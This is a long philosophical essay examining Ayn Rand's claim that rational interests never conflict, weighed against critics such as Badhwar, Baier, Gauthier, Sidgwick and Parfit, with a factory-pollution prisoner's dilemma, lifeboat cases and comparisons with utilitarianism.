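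## What happens when people's choices conflict?

According to Rand, the bookkeeper does have a reason of her own, because nobody really gains by harming someone else. In her Wisconsin lecture, she says "the rational interests of men do not clash" as long as nobody wants what he hasn't earned. If she is right, an egoist never has to choose between her own good and another person's rights.

Much of Rand's politics depends on the claim that people's interests don't fundamentally conflict. William Thomas (2010), in *Sidebar*, argues that a society that bans the initiation of force would be possible, and moral, only if this were true. Otherwise, some people could do well only by harming others, and under egoism they should do so.

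### Two applicants for one job

Rand's main defence of the claim is her 1962 essay *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests*. It starts from a question that students of Objectivism often asked. If two men apply for the same job and only one can get it, doesn't one of them benefit at the other's expense? Rand answers that the question ignores four considerations:

- Reality: wanting something doesn't make it good for a person. A rational man works out what is good for him, and doesn't pursue goals that contradict the facts or one another.
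- Context: he judges his interests over a lifetime, and never wants an end without considering the means. In a free society, that usually means trading with people who are free to refuse.
- Responsibility: he finds out what his goal requires instead of trusting that it will come about "somehow". Rand mentions a European architect who dreamed of giving poor Puerto Ricans refrigerators and tiled bathrooms, but thought that paying for them was someone else's concern.
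- Effort: jobs and wealth don't exist in a fixed quantity, because people produce them. A man may need a job, but he doesn't need any one particular job.

She then applies these points to the two applicants. Wanting the job doesn't entitle either of them to it. Both need a company that can afford to hire people, and she says a company with only one applicant would have to close, so the competition benefits even the man who loses. Whoever gets the job has earned it if the employer chose rationally, and the other man never had a right to it.

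Some of this is sensible. A man who doesn't get a job usually does better to look for another than to resent the winner, and he benefits every day from goods that competing companies produce. But he would also have had those benefits if he had won. Competition in general can be good for him even though losing this competition is bad for him. Inferring that the loss isn't bad for him because competition is good for him is close to the fallacy of composition that Caplan described on Econlib.

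Rand extends her argument to two men in love with the same woman. She says that love isn't a fixed quantity that the woman divides between them. Her feeling for one man doesn't depend on her feeling for the other, so the loser could never have had what the winner earned. That may console a man she would never have loved. But if she would happily have married the second man had the first not been there, then the first man's presence made the second worse off. Unlike a rejected job applicant, the second man can't simply look elsewhere, since Rand says in the same essay that the people one loves are irreplaceable.

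Rand limits the discussion to rational people in a free society, where everyone can avoid the irrational. How much her thesis claims therefore depends on what "rational" means. If it describes people who reason well about their own good, the thesis is a bold claim about the world. If rational people also never want the unearned, by definition, the thesis is much easier to defend, but it doesn't apply to the bookkeeper until someone has shown that it is irrational for her to want the customer's money. Rand can't use the harmony of rational interests to show that, because it covers only people who don't want the unearned.

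### Badhwar's counterexamples

Neera Badhwar gives three everyday counterexamples in *The Conflict of Rational Interests* (Cato Unbound), part of the 2010 exchange on Rand. Two candidates for a job are equally qualified and would be equally good for the business, and the one who loses is stuck for several years in a job so awful that it takes the joy out of work. Two people invent the same thing at the same time, and the one who lives closer to the patent office gets the patent. Badhwar's own career would go best in one city and her husband's in another, although they want to live together and each wants the other to flourish.

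The first example, a tie between candidates, challenges Rand's assumption that the winner has earned the job. Badhwar says she has seen such ties more than once, and that people then invent reasons why one candidate was better.

Badhwar also explains why she thinks the thesis seemed plausible. True beliefs can't contradict one another, and Rand apparently expects the same of rational wants. Badhwar sees no good reason to expect this. When wants conflict, she thinks it is rational to set priorities and make the best of the situation, but not to pretend that there was never a conflict and so nothing to regret. She seems right, because each applicant wants only to get the job himself, which is possible. It is impossible for both men to get it, but neither wants that.

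Roderick Long replies in the same Cato Unbound exchange that he means something more modest by the harmony of interests. He grants that the outcome that is best for one person may be incompatible with the outcome that is best for another. What he denies is that anyone can benefit from suppressing another person's interests in an immoral way. In his view, a candidate for the job should rank the possible outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

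1. He gets the job by moral means.
2. His rival gets it by moral means.
3. His rival gets it by immoral means.
4. He gets it by immoral means.

Long treats love in the same way. Francisco, one of the heroes of *Atlas Shrugged*, loves Dagny Taggart, who loves John Galt. Francisco would be happiest if Dagny loved and chose him, but if she loves Galt, he would rather she chose Galt. Long adds that he himself doesn't aspire to Francisco's serenity about spending time with Dagny and Galt together.

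Long gives Badhwar's other examples less attention. He considers patents unjust, so a dispute over one doesn't trouble him, and he notes that when he wrote, American law didn't award a patent to the first person to file (it has since 2013). On the couple, he says Aristotle never promised that people could satisfy all their rational desires. Badhwar answers that she more or less agrees if Long means only that nobody can benefit from acting immorally, but she doubts that this is all Rand meant.

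Douglas Rasmussen doubts it too. In *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010), he imagines that a university is considering only him and Long for an endowed chair. Each man's good would be better served if he got the chair himself. Because flourishing takes a different form for each person, Rasmussen thinks nobody can rule out such conflicts in principle. After Long explained his ranking, Rasmussen wrote in *The Other Shoe has Dropped and Some Parting Comments* (Cato Unbound) that Long had conceded that there are "righteous conflicts", in which neither side does anything wrong.

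Long's ranking is attractive, and most decent people would accept something like it. But it replaces the claim that people's interests harmonise with the claim that wrongdoing is never in the wrongdoer's interest, and the bookkeeper's $5,800 is a reason to doubt that. So Rand can't use the harmony of interests as a separate reason for the bookkeeper to be honest.

In *How Can One Create a Harmony of Interests Among People?*, Thomas (2010) weakens the thesis differently. He admits that reasonable, free people have conflicts. House buyers, for example, hope nobody else will bid, and shoppers enjoy the closing-down sales of chains whose stockholders have lost everything. He defends a harmony of interests rather than of particular goals. One person's success in life doesn't require anyone else's failure, and people in freer countries tend to live longer and to be richer and happier.

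That is an important truth about production and trade, and it counts against the view that the rich can only have got rich by taking from the poor. But even if most people can expect to do well in a free society, as these averages suggest, some may still gain by wronging others.

Thomas thinks the ban on force would lose its justification if people's interests did conflict, and Rasmussen disagrees with him about this too. Rasmussen thinks basic rights matter because they let people cooperate peacefully, and he doesn't assume that what is good for one person can never conflict with what is good for another. His view of what rights are for seems better, since people whose interests never conflicted would hardly need them. But it leaves open why an egoist should respect a right when doing so does him more harm than good.

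### Desires, interests and rights

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "conflict", which can apply to desires, interests or rights. Desires conflict when two people want things that can't both happen. Interests conflict when what would be best for one person over his lifetime rules out what would be best for another. Rights would conflict if nobody could respect one person's right without violating someone else's.

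Rand knows that desires conflict, and she is right that this needn't mean a conflict of interests. Two men may compete for a job that would make whoever got it miserable. Their rights don't conflict either. Each has a right to apply, but neither has a right to the job, because the employer has the right to decide whom to hire.

Her argument doesn't exclude a conflict of interests, though. She says that failing to give a man "what had never belonged to him" doesn't sacrifice his interests. But something can be in a person's interest without belonging to him. A farmer has no right to rain, for example, yet a drought harms him. The losing applicant has suffered no injustice, but he may be worse off for years because his rival applied.

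Rand could save much of what she wanted by admitting that interests conflict and saying that rights settle what each person may do about it. Everyone would then have to be able to exercise his own rights without interfering with anyone else's. That is easy enough to arrange for job applicants but much harder for neighbours who share water.

### Two factories on a lake

Suppose two factories draw water from the same lake and discharge waste into it. Treating its waste costs a factory 3 (in thousands of dollars a week, say). Each untreated discharge costs both factories 2, because they have to purify the water before using it. Depending on what they do, they end up with these results:

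| | B treats its waste | B doesn't treat its waste |
|---|---|---|
| A treats its waste | A: −3, B: −3 | A: −5, B: −2 |
| A doesn't treat its waste | A: −2, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Both owners would rather have two clean factories, and lose 3 each, than two dirty ones, and lose 4 each. But if B treats its waste, A's owner loses 3 by treating hers and only 2 by not treating it. If B doesn't, she loses 5 by treating hers and 4 by not treating it. Either way, she is better off by 1 if she doesn't treat her waste, because treatment costs her 3 and saves her only 2. It also saves B's owner 2, but an egoist doesn't count that. B's owner can reason in the same way, so they both pollute and both lose 4.

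Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither owner has confused a whim with an interest, since both the money and the clean water are useful to them. If Rand tells each owner to act in their own best interest, she seems to recommend a result that is worse for both.

An Objectivist's most natural reply is that the owners should think long-range. This often works for two neighbours. Suppose each treats her waste as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. An owner who pollutes then gains 1 in the first week and loses 1 in every later week, when both pollute and each gets −4 instead of −3. If there is at least an even chance each week that both will still be in business the next week, her expected loss is at least as large as her gain, so treating the waste is in her interest as long as she expects her neighbour to keep to the same policy.

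It works much less well for a large group. With a hundred factories on a larger lake, each untreated discharge might cost every factory 0.04. Each factory then loses 4 if they all pollute and 3 if they all treat their waste, as before. But an owner who stops treating her waste now saves 3 and loses only 0.04. The others may not be able to tell who did it, and if they respond by polluting too, they hurt one another more than they hurt her.

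The owners could instead sign a contract, which would suit Rand because nobody has to sign it. A penalty of 1.5 for each untreated discharge would make treatment the better choice for both factories. With only two factories on the lake, this may be enough. On the larger lake, however, an owner who refuses to sign while the other ninety-nine do gets almost clean water without treating her own waste. She breaks no promise, so the courts can't make her treat it unless discharging it violates the others' rights even without a contract.

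### Is pollution a kind of force?

An Objectivist may say that she was. Her waste physically enters water that other people use, and if that counts as initiating force, the government may stop her without anyone signing anything. Rand took roughly this position in her 1970 essay "The Left: Old and New", where she says the law can hold a man responsible if he demonstrably causes physical harm beyond his own property. When many people cause the problem together, as in a crowded city, she thinks lawmakers can define objective laws to protect everyone's rights, as they have for oil and airspace.

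This is a reasonable policy, and the threat of a fine changes the owners' incentives just as the contract did. But calling the discharge "force" doesn't explain why the law should favour clean water over cheap disposal. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the harm in such cases runs both ways. B suffers if A may discharge its waste, and A suffers if B may stop it. Whether A is attacking B or just using the lake depends on whether B has a right to clean water, and the movement of chemicals through the lake doesn't show whether B has that right.

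The rule also needs a limit, so someone has to decide how much pollution counts as force. Even treated water contains some waste, and smoke from cooking drifts into the neighbour's garden. If every particle that crosses a boundary counted as force, hardly anyone could run a factory or cook.

Rand sometimes wrote as if the test of physical force made such decisions unnecessary. In *No One Believes in the Non-Aggression Principle*, judgesabo quotes her claim that, because only physical force can violate rights, there is "a clear-cut division" between one person's rights and another's. That is true of murder and armed robbery, but in the case of the lake, people have to draw the boundary before they can say who has used force against whom.

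### Whose pig, whose spear?

Onkar Ghate thinks that people need a government to draw such boundaries. He supports this with two stories in *Rand (contra Nozick) on Individual Rights and the Emergence and Justification of Government* (2019), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In one, a man alone on a desert island has tamed a pig, and someone from a neighbouring tribe steals it. The question is whether the man may take some of the thief's property in return, or something that belongs to the thief's relatives. In the other, Robinson Crusoe invents a better spear, and Friday, a stranger who shares the island, wants to copy it. Ghate holds that the limits of property rights are unclear in both stories because the people have no objectively defined laws.

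Badhwar and Long ask in the encyclopedia why these people can't talk and agree on the limits. Crusoe would be sensible to encourage Friday to copy the spear and hunt with him. Badhwar and Long also cite European merchants, who from the eleventh century developed a common body of commercial law and set up their own courts to enforce it, without government involvement.

They are right that people can often settle such questions without a state. But whether people use a legislature, a merchants' court or a talk on the beach, they are deciding what the rights are, because the ban on force doesn't specify them. When Friday carves a copy of Crusoe's spear, he touches neither Crusoe nor the spear, so he takes something from Crusoe only if Crusoe owns the design as well. Rand supported patents and Long regards them as unjust, so they would give Friday opposite answers even though both condemn the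 initiation of force.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a more general difficulty about property in "Capitalism, Freedom and the Proletariat" (1979). Suppose a man tries to pitch his tent in someone else's large garden. The owner can call the police, who will make him leave. The law protects the owner's freedom to use her garden by taking away his freedom to camp in it. Cohen concluded that enforcing private property always restricts some people's choices, although defenders of capitalism tend to notice only the choices it protects.

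Rand would answer that the camper used force first, and that the police only use force in return. But pitching a tent on grass, like driving off in an unlocked car, counts as force only because the land or the car belongs to someone else.

Every alternative to private property also restricts people, so Cohen's point isn't an argument for abolishing it. If the garden belonged to the whole village, the police would have to stop anyone who tried to fence it off. An Objectivist can therefore accept the point and still defend private property by appealing to what human beings need to live, as Salmieri does with the chipmunk's store of nuts. This defence is strong for the pig and the spear, because without somebody's work the pig would be wild and the spear wouldn't exist. It is weaker for the lake, since neither factory made the water.

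### A lifeboat with room for one

Rand thought that philosophers gave far too much attention to emergencies. In 1961 the philosopher John Hospers asked her whether he should save a human life if it would take considerable time and effort. In her reply, *To John Hospers [Letter 464]*, she complains that advocates of altruism always derive moral rules from cases such as two men in a lifeboat that can carry only one. She doesn't say what the two men should do. "The fact is that men do not live in life-boats," she writes, and they should not base their view of the universe on one. New Ideal defends this approach, arguing that people need ethics mainly to guide them through everyday life.

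That is a fair warning about where to begin, just as a doctor wouldn't base her dietary advice on what castaways eat. But people do sometimes end up in lifeboats. When the ship *William Brown* sank in 1841, sailors threw more than a dozen passengers out of an overcrowded boat. An American court convicted one of the sailors of manslaughter, and the judge thought that they should have drawn lots. Someone can ask Rand what those sailors should have done without claiming that such emergencies are typical of life.

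In an extract from the Ayn Rand Institute's *The Ethics of Emergencies*, Rand defines an emergency as an unexpected, temporary event that makes human survival impossible. She insists that the basic principles of morality stay the same in an emergency and only their application differs. In a shipwreck, she says, a passenger should help to save the others, "though not at the expense of his own life". In her letter to Hospers, she adds that nobody can advocate sacrificing one life to another in the name of the value of human life.

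These principles give a fairly clear answer if one swimmer is already in the boat. He needn't get out, and the second swimmer may not drag him out. But if they both reach the boat at the same moment, neither has to give way and neither may sacrifice the other, and the principles don't say who gets the place. Rand seems to have accepted this. When someone in one of her audiences asked about killing an innocent person to save one's own life, she said that nobody could prescribe moral rules for lifeboat situations, and that two men could make opposite choices. Whatever a man chooses in such a case, she said, is right "subjectively". (The answer appears in *Ayn Rand Answers*, a collection published in 2005.)

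Rand's choice of word is surprising, but her answer is humane. Many people would hesitate to condemn a drowning man for what he does in his last seconds. But both swimmers may be perfectly rational, and each can live only if the other dies, so their rational interests conflict completely. Rand's thesis that rational interests don't conflict survives only because she restricts it to normal conditions, and the problem with the factories remains under those conditions.

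The case is also awkward when rights are clear. Suppose the second swimmer is stronger than the man in the boat. If survival is his standard, he should throw the other man out, since reputation and peace of mind are no use to him once he has drowned. Long's view implies that he shouldn't, because near the end of the Cato Unbound discussion Long ranks acting justly and dying above acting unjustly and living. Badhwar objects that one wrong act rarely ruins a character, and that it begs the question to assume that acting virtuously is always the more important part of a good life. She has a point, especially about a single act committed in terror. Long can still say that the swimmer couldn't respect himself afterwards, but whether that is true depends on the swimmer.

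### Baier's two candidates

The philosopher Kurt Baier thought that such conflicts refute egoism. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), he imagines two candidates for a country's presidency, B and K. Each has an interest in winning and so, he supposes, in having the other killed. According to egoism, then, B ought to kill K, and K ought to stop him. So when K defends himself, his act is wrong, because it prevents B from doing what B ought to do, and also not wrong, because K ought to do it. Since the same act can't be both, Baier concludes that egoism contradicts itself. He also objects that people need morality above all when their interests conflict, and that a theory on which each side ought to try to win can't settle those conflicts.

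Jesse Kalin's "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) answers the charge of contradiction by comparing life to a game of chess. A player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and put her king in check. It doesn't follow that she should want him to do so or help him. She can sit and hope that he misses the move. Likewise, K can agree that B ought to attack him and still do his best to prevent it. The contradiction arises only if it is wrong to stop someone from doing what he ought to do, and an egoist has no reason to believe that.

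Kalin is right that egoism is consistent, but his chess example doesn't answer Baier's complaint that egoism can't settle conflicts. The players can safely try to beat each other because the rules of chess already limit what they may do. Neither may attack the other or secretly move a piece. B and K need a rule of this kind, such as the rule that whoever gets more votes takes office and nobody uses violence. Egoism would have to require each of them to follow that rule even when he could win by breaking it.

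Rand would reply to Baier that it isn't in B's interest to kill for an office he hasn't earned, so egoism never tells him to. That may well be true of most candidates, since murderers seldom govern in peace. But to answer Baier completely, she would have to show that it is true of every candidate, and the prudent predator objection makes that hard to believe.

Kalin's defence also implies something Rand would not accept, that an egoist with rivals often does best to keep his egoism to himself, just as the chess player does best not to point out the bishop. Kalin acknowledged this, but Rand spent decades urging everyone to be selfish. That was strange advice for an egoist to give her competitors if interests conflict as often as Baier believed. Her thesis that interests never conflict would remove this problem, which helps to explain why she held on to it so firmly.

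### Gauthier's bargain

Baier himself held that a morality consists of rules that override self-interest, and that everyone benefits when everyone accepts them. The factories fit this description well. A rule that requires treatment makes each owner spend more on treatment than it saves her, yet both owners are better off with the rule than without it. But it still has to be rational for each owner to obey the rule.

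David Gauthier tried to prove this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumes that people care about satisfying their own preferences, whatever those are, and asks what kind of person does best by that standard. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever is best for himself at the moment. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates on fair terms, but only with people she expects to cooperate too, and she does so even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers do better because others can partly see what they are like and offer them bargains they wouldn't offer a cheat.

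The factory numbers show when he is right. Suppose that a share r of factory owners are constrained and that each owner shares a lake with one other owner chosen at random. Let p be the chance that two constrained owners recognise each other and both treat their waste. Let q be the chance that a straightforward owner fools a constrained one into treating hers while he pollutes. In every other case, both pollute and get −4. Compared with that result, mutual treatment is worth 1 more, fooling someone is worth 2 more, and being fooled costs 1. So on average they can expect:

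constrained owner = −4 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

straightforward owner = −4 + 2 × r × q

If half the owners are constrained, p is 60 percent and q is 10 percent, a constrained owner can expect −3.75 and a straightforward one −3.9, so honesty does better. If q rises to 30 percent, the figures become −3.85 and −3.7, and cheating does better. In general, honesty does better only if p ÷ q is greater than 1 + 1 ÷ r. When half the owners are constrained, they must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Even when almost everyone is constrained, the ratio has to be more than two.

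This is a better argument than any of Rand's for holding back when interests conflict, because it starts from the premise that they do and then shows how much a person gains by being honest. It probably describes many small towns, professions and friendships. It is weakest where people can't see each other's characters. The bookkeeper may never have met the customer who paid twice, so she gains little in dealing with him from being recognisably honest.

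Gauthier's bargain needs a starting point, too. If A's owner could threaten to pour extra poison into the lake unless B's owner paid her not to, she would get much better terms. Gauthier rules this out with a principle adapted from John Locke, that nobody may improve his position by making someone else's worse. He argues that rational people wouldn't willingly keep to an agreement that rested on such threats. He may be right, but people with no better alternative often keep to unfair agreements, so Gauthier, like Rand, has to establish something close to a right before the bargaining starts.

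He also accepts that morality in his sense covers only people who can benefit from dealing with one another. Someone too severely disabled to offer anything in return falls outside it. Rand could hardly accept this, since she thought every human being has a right to his own life.

The hardest question for Gauthier is why a constrained person should keep an agreement once she has nothing more to gain from it. Suppose the two swimmers reach the lifeboat together. If they fight over it, each has a one-in-three chance of getting it, and if neither does, both drown. If they draw lots instead, each has an even chance, which is better for both of them provided that the loser lets go. Gauthier holds that if it was rational to become the kind of person who lets go, it is rational to let go. But the loser has already had the benefit of the draw, and letting go now means drowning. An egoist who considers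 only his own future good will fight for the boat, and if the other swimmer expects this, they will never draw lots.

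## How does it compare with consequentialism?

A utilitarian can tell the two swimmers to draw lots and the loser to let go, since one of them is then sure to live. The loser's life counts for exactly as much as the winner's, and if he fights for it, they may both die.

Rand had more in common with the utilitarians than she liked to admit. Both judge conduct by the end it serves, and neither looks to God or tradition for that end. Their deepest disagreement is about whose good counts. Rand tells each person to pursue his own good, while a utilitarian counts everyone's equally. Someone who loses out under utilitarianism may ask why he should care about a stranger's life as much as his own, and Rand would have thought this an excellent question. They also disagree about what the good is, because Rand starts from life while Bentham and Mill start from pleasure.

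### Mill's proof

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill admits that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove", but he offers considerations that he thinks should persuade a reasonable person. In *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, Miller (2019) divides them into three steps: happiness is desirable as an end, the general happiness is desirable as an end, and nothing else is.

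For the first step, Mill says that just as the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that they ought to desire it, and people desire many things they shouldn't. Miller answers that Mill claims only to have evidence. If happiness weren't worth wanting, the whole human race would have made the same mistake, which is hard to believe.

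Like Mill, Rand starts from what living things pursue, in her case their own survival, and has to show that it is good. Mill's starting point is safer because nearly everybody wants to be happy, while salmon and honeybees don't always act to stay alive.

In the second step, Mill reasons that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Critics accuse him of the fallacy of composition. Miller replies that such reasoning is sometimes sound. A pallet of heavy gold bars is heavy, even though a bushel of round apples isn't round, and happiness may well add up as weight does. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good.

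That is plausible, but Mill needs more. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, notes that critics accuse Mill of confusing two senses of "all". If every household in a street wants its own roof mended, the households together want all the roofs mended, but perhaps none of them cares about the roof next door. Likewise, the total happiness can be good for all people as a group without being good for each person, and the individuals are the ones who have to decide what to do.

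The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests a more charitable reading, on which Mill assumes that morality, unlike prudence, is impartial and concludes that it aims at happiness as such, whoever has it. He is then not trying to derive concern for others from concern for oneself. This makes the argument respectable, but an egoist will reject the assumption of impartiality. Critics say Rand has the opposite problem, because she presupposes egoism when she moves from the value of life to the value of one's own life. Mill's argument needs the added premise that other people's good gives a person reasons to act, which Rand's argument has to deny.

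The third step is that people desire nothing except happiness. Mill knows that some people want virtue for its own sake, and that misers want money they will never spend. He answers that both began as means to happiness and became parts of it. Moore asked sarcastically whether the miser's coins were now in his mind. Miller suggests that the miser, strictly speaking, wants the pleasure of having them. But a dying mother who buys an annuity for her children seems to want *them* to be comfortable, and she won't live to enjoy their comfort. Sayre-McCord, who defends most of the proof, says he can't accept its psychology.

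### Sidgwick's stalemate

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick concedes in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an egoist can escape the proof of utilitarianism. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view, a utilitarian can ask why other people's happiness isn't equally good. But the egoist can instead say only that his happiness is the rational end for *him*. Sidgwick thinks he is entitled to say so, because the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and a person is concerned with the quality of his own life in a way that he isn't concerned with anyone else's.

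This doesn't show that the egoist is right. Sidgwick also found it as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he ought to do whatever would most promote general happiness. An egoist can't refute Sidgwick by pointing out that other people's happiness isn't his own, because Sidgwick already knows that and doesn't think it matters.

The conflict would be harmless if doing good were always in one's own interest. Sidgwick concluded that the law, public opinion and conscience usually reward good conduct but not always, especially as utilitarians demand larger sacrifices than ordinary morality. He had more hope for sympathy. He thought nothing was more flagrantly imprudent than selfishness, because selfish people soon grow bored and miss out on the pleasure of helping those they love. But people feel most sympathy for a very few others, so when duty requires a man to put strangers before his wife,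 his sympathy makes the duty harder. Sympathy also makes someone who spends his life relieving misery share a good deal of it.

A just God could make up the difference, but Sidgwick found no assurance in morality itself that one exists. He concluded that when duty and self-interest really conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and we have to decide by impulse. In his first edition he called the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct "fore-doomed to inevitable failure".

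In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore denied that there was any such problem. He argued that "my own good" makes sense only if it is good, without qualification, for me to have the thing, and then everyone has as much reason as I do to want me to have it. Rand held almost the opposite view, that "good" makes no sense unless we specify for whom. Her view seems more plausible, as the penicillin example suggests, but the example leaves open whether other people have a reason to help the patient.

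If Sidgwick is right, a utilitarian can't show that the swimmer who fights for his life is irrational, and can only hope that he cares about the other man. Sidgwick's argument is a bigger problem for Rand. She thought that altruism was a betrayal of reason, but the argument allows her to say only that a reasonable person *may* put himself first. Sidgwick also saw that the dispute would end if self-interest and duty were in complete harmony. Rand asserted something like that harmony, but Sidgwick looked for evidence of it and didn't find enough.

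The philosopher Derek Parfit raises another objection to egoism in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Rand tells people to choose their goals in terms of a whole lifetime, so a man of twenty should save for his old age. But if he may ask why he should give up a pleasure for another person, he can also ask why he should give it up now for the man he will be at seventy. Parfit argues that egoists can't easily answer both questions. If they say that it doesn't matter when a benefit comes, a utilitarian can argue similarly that it doesn't matter who gets it. If they say that a person needs to care only about himself, someone else can argue similarly that he needs to care only about the present.

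Rand would answer that the man of seventy will be the same man, and that a human life is a continuous whole. Most people find this plausible. It gives a person good reason to take special care of his own future, but he may have reason to care about other people's futures too.

### Rand against Bentham and Mill

Rand never discussed the proof in detail. In her Wisconsin lecture, she puts Bentham and Mill among the "social hedonists" and makes two main complaints about them.

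Rand's first complaint about consequentialists is that they take desires as given. If the goal is to satisfy as many desires as possible, she says, then one man's desire to produce and another's desire to rob him have equal standing. A man whose car is stolen has a desire frustrated, but so does a man who wants a car that its owner won't give him. She concludes that people who accept this standard can only fight each other.

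Bentham would have said that a car thief's pleasure counts but seldom outweighs the harm. The owner loses his car, his neighbours start to worry about theirs, and people have less reason to work for things that others can take. This is true, but Rand can fairly object that the pleasure of stealing shouldn't count at all. A utilitarian who counts it has to admit that, if enough thieves enjoyed stealing enough, they would be right to steal.

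Mill has a better reply, because he didn't treat all satisfactions alike. He says human beings have faculties "more elevated than the animal appetites", and once people are aware of these faculties, they won't call anything happiness that leaves them out. He thought people who had experienced two pleasures were the proper judges of which was better. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he also treats desires as evidence of what is valuable, not as what makes it valuable. Other utilitarians have gone further and said a good life consists of things such as health, knowledge and friendship, even for someone who foolishly doesn't want them.

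A utilitarian could even agree with Rand that people do best when they think for themselves, work productively and take pride in it. The utilitarian would then aim to bring about as many lives of that kind as possible. Rand's complaint about desire wouldn't apply to this position, so she would have to rely on her second complaint, that utilitarians sacrifice the individual to the group.

Rand describes the collective as "everybody except himself", and compares the altruist's ideal person to a shmoo, a comic-strip animal that was delighted to be eaten. This is unfair to Mill, who quotes Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. That includes the person acting. Mill requires him to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between his own happiness and other people's, so he shouldn't help if he would lose more than others would gain.

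Rand did know that some utilitarians let a man include "his own whims among the millions of others". Her point still holds when his happiness is counted, because one person's happiness is very little beside that of millions. A utilitarian weighs his own happiness fairly, then gives up all of it if doing so produces more happiness overall. John Rawls, whose politics were opposed to Rand's, made a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that utilitarians don't take seriously the distinction between persons. A woman who endures a painful operation to enjoy better health later gets the benefit herself. If she endures it for her neighbour, no benefit to her makes up for the pain, however large the neighbour's gain.

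### Parfit on theories that defeat themselves

Parfit also asked whether following a theory helps people achieve the aims it gives them. In definitions quoted by Adams (1989), he calls a theory *indirectly individually* self-defeating if a person who tries to achieve those aims will, on the whole, achieve them less well. It is *directly collectively* self-defeating if everyone achieves their aims less well when everyone successfully does what it recommends.

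Pursuing self-interest can make a person worse off. The New York Review of Books mentions Parfit's example of a young woman who strives so hard to become a good writer that she harms herself. A utilitarian can defeat her own aim in the same way if she thinks so constantly about the general happiness that she never loves anyone in particular. Neither failure is a serious objection, because people can have good reasons under either theory to stop trying so hard, including selfish reasons to become less selfish.

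The second kind of failure is more serious for Rand. The two factory owners who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Utilitarian owners would avoid this. Treating her waste costs each owner 3 and saves the two factories 4 between them, so each would treat it whatever the other did. Parfit (1979) explains in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* that people who all successfully follow a theory with a single common aim can't thereby make that aim go worse, whereas people who all successfully follow a theory that gives each of them a different aim can make their aims go worse.

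Ordinary partiality has the same fault. Suppose each of two fathers has a dose of medicine that would help his own child a little and the other man's child a lot. If both men put their own children first, both children do worse than if each man had helped the other's child.

Derek Parfit didn't think that this refutes the self-interest theory, because the theory is about what is rational for one person, and each factory owner does better by polluting. It would be more damaging to a morality, since people are supposed to be able to teach a morality to everyone and hope that they all follow it. Rand offered egoism as a morality, so she can't use this defence. She has to either deny that polluting serves the owners' interests or let rules override those interests.

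### Two kinds of rules

Many utilitarians also prefer rules. Miller explains that rule utilitarians consider an act right if it accords with the set of rules whose general adoption would produce the most happiness. Rule egoists hold that a person should follow the rules that would best serve his own interests over a lifetime. Rand's insistence on principles makes her sound like a rule egoist, although she didn't use the term.

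Rule utilitarianism and rule egoism both offer rules to people who would otherwise make biased guesses under pressure. They differ over a rule such as "steal when you are sure that nobody will find out". A rule utilitarian rejects it easily, because if everybody adopted it, nobody could trust a bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who is a rule egoist can't reject it on that ground, because she is choosing a rule only for herself and other people will go on being honest. She could choose the rule that would be best for her if everyone followed it, but her own interests give her no reason to care about that imaginary situation.

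The rule utilitarian has a similar problem with exceptions. If he follows rules because they make people happy, it is strange for him to keep one when he knows that breaking it will make people happier. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship". But the rule utilitarian at least has a reason to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, because he already cares about everyone.

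### The transplant surgeon

In a case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous in 1976, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy person arrives whose organs would suit all five. If the surgeon kills him and transplants his organs, one person dies and five live.

A utilitarian who judges each act separately seems committed to telling the surgeon to kill. The utilitarian can reply that such killings get discovered, that patients would stop going to hospital, and that a surgeon who is willing to kill will probably make terrible mistakes. These replies are sensible, but they resemble the Objectivist's replies about the bookkeeper. A critic can stipulate that nobody will ever know, or raise the number of lives at stake until it outweighs the other harms.

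Mill says that a person doing good should make sure he isn't violating anyone's rights, by which he means their "legitimate and authorized expectations". A hospital visitor certainly expects not to be killed for his organs. But Mill thought that rights themselves depend on what makes people happy, so he would still have to explain why the visitor's right holds when violating it would save a net four lives. The best answer available is the rule utilitarian's, that everybody would be frightened of surgeons if surgeons in general felt free to kill visitors secretly.

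Rand would have forbidden the killing because she held that no one may start using force and that nobody exists to serve other people's ends. Most people also believe the killing is wrong, and she can reach that conclusion without adding up the consequences. An egoist surgeon also has no obvious motive for the crime, since the five patients are strangers to him.

But suppose that only one patient needs an organ, and she is the surgeon's wife, whom he loves more than anything. A healthy stranger has a heart that would suit her. Utilitarians have trouble forbidding the surgeon to kill when it would save several patients, but they can easily forbid it here, because it would save only one life by ending another and would also frighten people. Rand would forbid it just as firmly, but she calls the surgeon's own happiness his highest moral purpose, and that happiness may depend on his wife's survival.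 If he asks what he would gain by respecting the stranger's rights, she has to rely on her disputed claim that nobody really gains by violating them.

### "The Ethics of Emergencies"

Rand wrote about what a man may do for his wife in "The Ethics of Emergencies" (1963). She begins by complaining that people approach ethics by asking whether they should risk their lives for someone who is drowning or hanging over an abyss. She thinks altruism has taught them to regard any concern for others as selfless, so they suppose they must either sacrifice themselves or care about nobody. She calls people who choose to care about nobody psychopaths.

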